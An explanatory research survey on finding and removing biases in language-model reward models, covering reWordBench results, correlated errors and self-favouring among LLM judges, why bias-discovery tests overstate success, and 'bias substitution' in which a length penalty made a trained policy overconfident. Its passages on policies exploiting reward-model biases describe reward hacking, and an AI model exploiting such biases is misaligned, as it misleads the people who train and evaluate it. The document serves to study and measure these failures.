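| Evaluation | Where the responses come from | What decides which is better |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing pairs | The benchmark's labels |
| reWordBench | RewardBench pairs, altered by templates, GPT-4o and speech tools | RewardBench's labels |
| Best-of-N on RewardBench prompts | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4 |
| Best-of-N on WildGuardTest (safety) | Gemma-2-9B | A safety classifier |
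| Best-of-N on GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma-2-9B | The correct answer |

None of these uses Gemini to write or judge the test items, which avoids the most direct kind of sharing. reWordBench comes closest to a fresh test. Its alterations include adding quotation marks, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and appending phrases such as "and true is true". Crome trains on none of these alterations. The dataset wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. With a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, Crome scored 72.7%, compared with 64.7% for the data-augmentation method RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

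Some of this lead reflects better judgement in general, since Crome also leads RRM on the unaltered RewardBench, by 87.8% to 82.5%. The paper reports that the alterations reduce accuracy by a relative 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, a much smaller difference than the scores suggest. The researchers also compared several kinds of neutral pair on the same two benchmarks. Irrelevant questions worked best on RewardBench, while rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content worked best on reWordBench.

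To check whether the method depends on Gemini, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-27B naming the qualities and writing the edits. The lead over RRM fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench and from 5.3 to 2.6 on RewardBench. They emphasise that the method still works with a weaker model, but more than half of its advantage on reWordBench depended on which model was used. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so the experiment provides little evidence about blind spots the two might share.

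The researchers acknowledge that whether Crome copes with entirely new kinds of bias is still an empirical question. Searching the finished reward model for biases could help answer it, provided the search didn't rely on Gemini again. If Gemini were the proposer, rewriter and judge, the search would favour faults that Gemini can name and would mark down, which are also the faults that its edits for Crome are most likely to have covered.

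### How alike language models' errors are

Using a different language model for each job would help only if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

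Having the same developer explains only part of this. On HELM, two models from the same company agree on wrong answers about 2 points more often, while two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company adds 6.6 points, a shared architecture adds 7.6, and the same difference in accuracy adds 5. Pairing the best models from two companies may therefore provide less diversity than one would expect from different developers. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

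Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would give 65%, $\kappa$ is 0.43. Among 130 models, $\kappa$ between models from different developers rose with capability. The trend was stronger for models tuned to follow instructions, which are the kind that discovery tools use.

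The same study found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A judge that uses its own knowledge to mark answers will accept any error it would make itself.

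Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study a case closer to debiasing, in which one language model writes the training data and later acts as judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against each other. For a pair of judges, the leakage score is the average percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the mean of the two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the mean is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the mean.

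For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage scores averaged 24% with one student model and 28% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, they were 16% and 22%, and for GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero. The near-zero scores could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both judges have the same preferences. If both gave GPT-4o's student a 60% win rate, the score would be zero even if the student deserved only 50%. A low leakage score is therefore poor evidence that two models are independent.

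None of these studies measured whether language models overlook the same reward model biases. Choosing the same wrong option in an exam is different from failing to notice odd spacing, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that two models miss biases independently, particularly when both are highly capable.

### When a test reports 81% and the truth is 20%

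An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a reward model has 100 biases, 20 easy to notice and 80 hard. A debiasing method removes each easy bias with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.025, and a discovery tool finds them with the same probabilities. Within each group, the method and the tool succeed or fail independently of each other.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
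|---|---|---|---|
| Biases in the untreated model | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Removed by the method | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by searching the untreated model | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found there and removed by the method | 16.2 | 0.05 | 16.25 |
| Remaining in the treated model | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Found by searching the treated model | 1.8 | 1.95 | 3.75 |

The method removes 20 of the model's 100 biases, leaving 80. But a test built from the 20 biases the tool found in the untreated model would show 16.25 of them gone, a removal rate of 81%. Searching the treated model seems to confirm this rate, since the tool now finds about 4 biases, down from 20.

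Searching both models and merging the lists, which corrects the distortion from searching only one, barely helps here. If the two searches are independent within each group, the combined list has about 22 biases, of which the method has removed 16.25, or 74%. New test pairs don't help either, because the biases on the list are real and correctly measured but unrepresentative.

The size of the error has a simple form. Let $m$ be the probability that the method removes a given bias and $t$ the probability that the tool finds it. Then

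$$\text{reported share}=\bar m+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,t)}{\bar t},$$

where the bars are averages over all biases and the covariance measures how far the method and the tool do well on the same ones. Here $\bar m$ and $\bar t$ are both 0.2 and the covariance is 0.1225, which adds 61 points. If the covariance were zero, the test would report the right figure on average, even if the tool missed most biases.

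A bias that is easy to find isn't always easy to remove. Sycophancy is easy to identify, but it resisted the correction by Fein and colleagues. Cases like this lower the covariance and make a test more accurate, so the example probably overstates the problem in most real studies. Nobody has measured the covariance for a real method and tool.

### Making the misses less alike

Using models from different companies is easy and worth doing, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests a modest benefit. Suppose that, in the example, changing the model lets the tool find 5% of the hard biases instead of 2.5%, but only 80% of the easy ones. On the test, the method would still appear to have removed 72.5%. Changing the prompts may matter as much as changing the model, since what a search finds depends heavily on its topics.

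A search that doesn't start from a language model's ideas could produce a better test. A tool that found every bias with probability 0.05, easy or hard, would find only five, a quarter as many as the other tool, but the test would give 20% on average. With five biases the figure would be very noisy, so measuring the method well would take many such searches. Attribution and adversarial search come closer to this kind of tool because they can pick up patterns that nobody has described. They still have their own gaps, which come from features missing in a dictionary or from a second reward model trained on the same labels. Their advantage also shrinks if a language model then has to name each find and decide whether it is a fault, so programmed edits and pairs with an objectively wrong answer are preferable where possible.

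Human auditors can catch errors that language models accept, as they did with many of Adv-RM's attacks. But reward models learn from human choices, so they share some biases with people. An auditor who finds long or agreeable answers more convincing will tend to approve the same padding and flattery the original annotators did. People are most useful as auditors when they have time to check facts and did not label the training data. It also helps to show them high-scoring responses before giving them a list of suspected biases, so they can notice ones that aren't on it.

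### Estimating what remains

Testers can measure how much a tool misses by planting biases in a reward model, provided they include some that a language model wouldn't readily suggest. A program could choose biases at random, such as a preference for responses whose second sentence has an even number of words. The planted attributes should also vary in how often they occur. Testers could then run the debiasing method and the discovery tool separately on the same reward model and count the biases that both miss, which would measure the covariance directly. The result would still depend on whether planted biases resemble those that reward models acquire from real data.

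In principle, testers can also estimate the total number of natural biases by dividing the number found by the tool's success rate on planted ones. In the example, finding two hard biases at a rate of 0.025 implies that there are about 80. But if the tool had happened to find one or four, the estimate would be 40 or 160. The rate is also hard to measure, because with 40 planted hard biases there is a 36% chance that the tool finds none.

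Comparing two discovery tools seems to offer a way round this. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For two tools that find $n_1$ and $n_2$ biases with $n_{12}$ in common, the corresponding estimate is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}.$$

Suppose a second tool has the same strengths and weaknesses as the one in the example. Each finds 20 biases, and 16.25 of these are shared, so the estimated total is $400/16.25$, or about 25. Together the tools have found 23.75 different biases, so the search looks 96% complete even though it has found fewer than a quarter of the 100.

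The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the two tools find biases independently. When both are good at finding the same easy biases, the overlap is large however many hard ones remain, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum. A small overlap is more informative because it suggests that many biases are still undiscovered, but testers first have to rule out other explanations. The tools may have described the same bias in different words, reported false alarms, or specialised in different kinds of bias, any of which would make the estimate too high.

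## Theory and training runs on what a test set says about a trained policy

Even if a test covers every bias, a debiased reward model can do well on it and still train a policy that behaves no better than before, or worse. This can happen because testers choose the responses in a test, whereas a policy in training writes its own and moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues study this problem with proofs, a training run and a survey of published debiasing methods.

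### Two distributions of responses

The fixed prompts and responses in a test form the audit distribution. A trained policy's responses form another, which depends on the starting model as well as on the reward. Suppose training fully optimises the reward $R$, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The resulting policy is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

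When $\beta$ is small, tiny differences in reward have large effects on the trained policy. For example, 1% of the starting policy's responses might share a habit that adds 0.08 to the reward. With $\beta=0.02$, the value in the training run described below, the formula multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^4$, or about 55, so it appears in 36% of the trained policy's responses. A test built from ordinary responses would contain few examples of the habit and show that the reward model prefers it only slightly.

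### Possible outcomes of removing one bias

Lamparth and colleagues describe responses by features, meaning measurable properties such as length or expressed confidence. A feature is spurious if it doesn't help predict the true reward (how good the response really is) once the prompt and the other features are known.

Their standard debiasing method approximates the reward as a weighted sum of features over the audit distribution, then subtracts the targeted feature's term:

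$$M_i(R)=R-g_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature and $g_i$ its weight. If every extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the approximation, the method takes 0.3 off the reward per 100 words. Repeating the fit on the same responses gives the feature a weight of exactly zero, so the corrected model passes this check automatically.

The real outcome depends on how a policy trained on the corrected reward differs from one trained on the original. Lamparth and colleagues classify this outcome by the change in average true reward, $\Delta J$, and the change in the average of each other spurious feature, $\Delta_j$.

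| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| None | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The right-hand column includes decreases, so it is broader than the word "substitution" suggests. A length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would count as a contaminated success, though few people would object to it. The outcome can also change if the method estimates $g_i$ on a different audit distribution.

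### Why scores on fixed responses can't separate them

The first theorem fixes the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the audit distribution, and varies only the starting policy. For any $\beta$, there are four starting policies for which the correction leads to successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection respectively. Any score computed on the audit distribution is the same in all four cases, so it cannot distinguish them. This includes accuracy, win rates and even scores that use the true reward.

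The proof uses a simple model with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. Only quality counts towards the true reward. In the starting policy's responses, length has a correlation $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality. Rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany it, so removing that reward changes average confidence by $-\rho/\beta$ and the true reward by $-\sigma/\beta$. The table uses invented correlations and sets $\beta$ to 1.

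| $\rho$ (length and confidence) | $\sigma$ (length and quality) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's long responses hedge more and are better. A policy that is no longer rewarded for length therefore gives more confident but worse responses. A test on other responses can't reveal this, because it depends on how length correlates with hedging and quality in the starting policy's own responses.

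The theory assumes single exchanges, training that reaches the optimum given above, bounded rewards and features, and no redundant features. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is fragile for text, since a very short response cannot contain many exclamation marks.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on the audit distribution being separate from the starting policy. If testers sampled the starting policy's responses, they could in principle weight each one by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and work out what the trained policy would do. With a small $\beta$, almost all the weight would fall on a few responses, so this would take an impractical number of samples. Still, a test on the starting policy's responses should be more informative than a test on another model's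 responses.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards, even for a known starting policy. Doubling every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. Removing a feature usually changes the scale, so a correction can alter how far the policy moves without changing the reward model's test score. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy when used for PPO.

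### What to measure on the policy

According to the second theorem, $\Delta J$ and the $\Delta_j$ for every other spurious feature are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is mainly useful for specifying what a study should report. Reporting all of this requires a measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features, and preference data can't fully supply either.

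As a practical test, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. They ask researchers to report a measure of correctness, the scale of the rewards before and after the correction, and the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

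In the training run, the policy got worse in ways that a test of length bias would miss. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
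|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

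Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful bias substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already score lower. This fits the audit by Fein and colleagues, who found that the same reward model penalises hedged answers.

The run doesn't show that rising confidence caused the loss of accuracy, though. The length penalty might also lead the policy to stop working through a question before answering it, which could lower accuracy by itself. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help to separate these explanations. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model's bias against hedging would not be needed to explain the rise.

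The penalty was also severe. At the strongest setting, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by 8 points. In Zhang, Huo and colleagues' tests of this reward model, the gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens was about 21 points. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's length preference. A correction of the right size might do less harm.

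### Two published corrections and a survey

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models with best-of-N selection. The first, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how the reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

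That figure pools responses to all prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. All five favoured longer responses on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

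Testers could have found part of this problem without a trained policy, by calculating the correlation within each prompt on fixed responses. The re-test is therefore good evidence against the pooled correlation, but weaker evidence that every score on fixed responses would fail.

The second correction edited the reward model's activations using a method from Fein and colleagues (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers). It improved the measured true reward for four of the five reward models and reduced it for the other. The re-tests didn't track other spurious features, so the failures could be either overcorrection or substitution.

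The survey covered 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five of them, including the two re-tested methods, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 found that true reward rose in a policy's responses, but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in a policy's responses. By this standard, no work in the survey has shown that its method removed a bias cleanly, though most of the methods may have worked. The standard is new and requires more evidence than these researchers set out to provide.

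### Found biases as features to track

Discovery tools can help list the spurious features, which is the main practical difficulty with the second theorem. The three that Lamparth and colleagues suggest are a starting point, but at least two of them, length and sycophancy, are linked. They studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not clearly do so in their training run.

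A search can add features that few people would have listed, such as the precise uncertainty ranges that He and colleagues suspected RM-Mistral-7B of rewarding. Testers can then count how often each feature appears in responses from the policy trained on the original reward and from the one trained on the corrected reward.

A longer list also produces more false alarms, so testers need to correct for the number of features, as Wang and colleagues did for their candidate attributes. Testers should also count each feature separately by topic, because a policy that responded to a bias like triple spacing could show the feature more on some topics and less on others while the overall average stayed the same.

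A good result covers only the features on the list, however long the list is. Lamparth and colleagues write that such a test can certify at most "no substitution within the measured panel". Testers can look for biases that aren't on the list by searching the trained policies' responses, for example by asking a language model how one policy's responses differ from the other's. A bias found this way has at least appeared in training.

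### Biases that a policy never uses

Some found biases may have no effect on training. Triple spaces, for example, did not appear in any of the sampled responses that Wang and colleagues checked. In theory, though, with $\beta=0.02$, a gain of 1.2 in reward multiplies the odds of triple spaces by $e^{60}$. On topics with such a gain, the optimal policy would use them in almost every response, even if the starting policy wrote them once in a billion.

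Training can reinforce only what the policy writes. If a habit appears in one in a billion responses, a run that samples 600,000 responses has less than a 0.1% chance of including it. A policy could also reach a rare habit gradually if every step raised the reward, but the search's route to triple spaces would not have worked in training because its early steps lowered the reward.

A bias is more of a concern when it rewards something the policy already does often. A third of the sampled responses about conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance, so the policy could do this more often from the first steps of training. Testers can check a bias by sampling, say, 16 responses per prompt and seeing whether the attribute is more common among the highest-scoring responses. If the attribute never appears, the bias is little help in predicting how this policy will behave, though it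 could still matter for a different starting model.

### More bias from an unbiased reward model

A policy's responses can also become more biased even when the reward model has no such bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a helpful, safe response that kept mentioning AI or a harmful, unhelpful one that didn't.

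They then tested four reward models unconnected to this policy on 1,000 matched pairs of responses. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both responses in each pair, with similar content but frequent mentions of AI in only one. They also used the same reward models for best-of-N selection from the policy's responses.

| Reward model | Prefers the matched version with "AI" | Average reward of the policy's responses with "AI" | Average reward of those without |
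|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

In matched pairs, all four reward models give lower scores to responses with the keyword, yet selecting responses with each model made the keyword more common as N grew. For Skywork-Llama-8B, mentioning AI lowers the reward by about 4.5 points in the pairs, but the policy's responses with the keyword score 31 points higher than those without it because they are much better in other ways.

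The reward models correctly score a helpful response that mentions AI above a harmful one that doesn't. Penalizing the keyword more heavily would change the selection only if the penalty outweighed the difference in quality, and then the reward models would select harmful responses. The problem is that the policy's better responses are also the ones that contain the keyword. When Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose responses with and without the keyword were about equally good, best-of-N selection no longer made the keyword more common.

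In other experiments, they trained reward models on preferences between the policy's own responses. These models, including three designed to resist such errors, did acquire a bias towards the keyword. The three were InfoRM, which is meant to discard information irrelevant to the preference labels, WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM, which uses data augmentation.

| Reward model | Prefers the matched version with "AI" | Highest keyword rate during PPO |
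|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

InfoRM favours the keyword more often than the ordinary model does in matched pairs, but the policy trained on it used the keyword much less. The pairs therefore did not predict which policy would be more biased. InfoRM's policy also improved less overall, with a win rate of 64% against the starting policy, compared with more than 90% for WARM's, so it may have used the keyword less because it learned less from its reward model.

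A policy with no built-in link between quality and the keyword can also pick up a reward model's bias. Hahm and colleagues trained two such policies against reward models that had learned from the biased preferences. The share of responses containing the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% with Llama-3.2-3B. Best-of-N selection with SARM, which disfavours the keyword, slightly lowered the rate in both. The increases under training are direct evidence that a learned bias can affect a policy, at least when about a tenth of the policy's responses already show the attribute.

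Hahm and colleagues built the first policy deliberately and say it is an open question whether the same pattern arises in ordinary training. When a trained policy starts to show more of some attribute, testers can check whether the reward model is responsible by removing the attribute from the policy's own responses and rescoring them. If the reward falls, the reward model favours the attribute. If it doesn't, the attribute probably spread because it accompanied something else the reward model favours.
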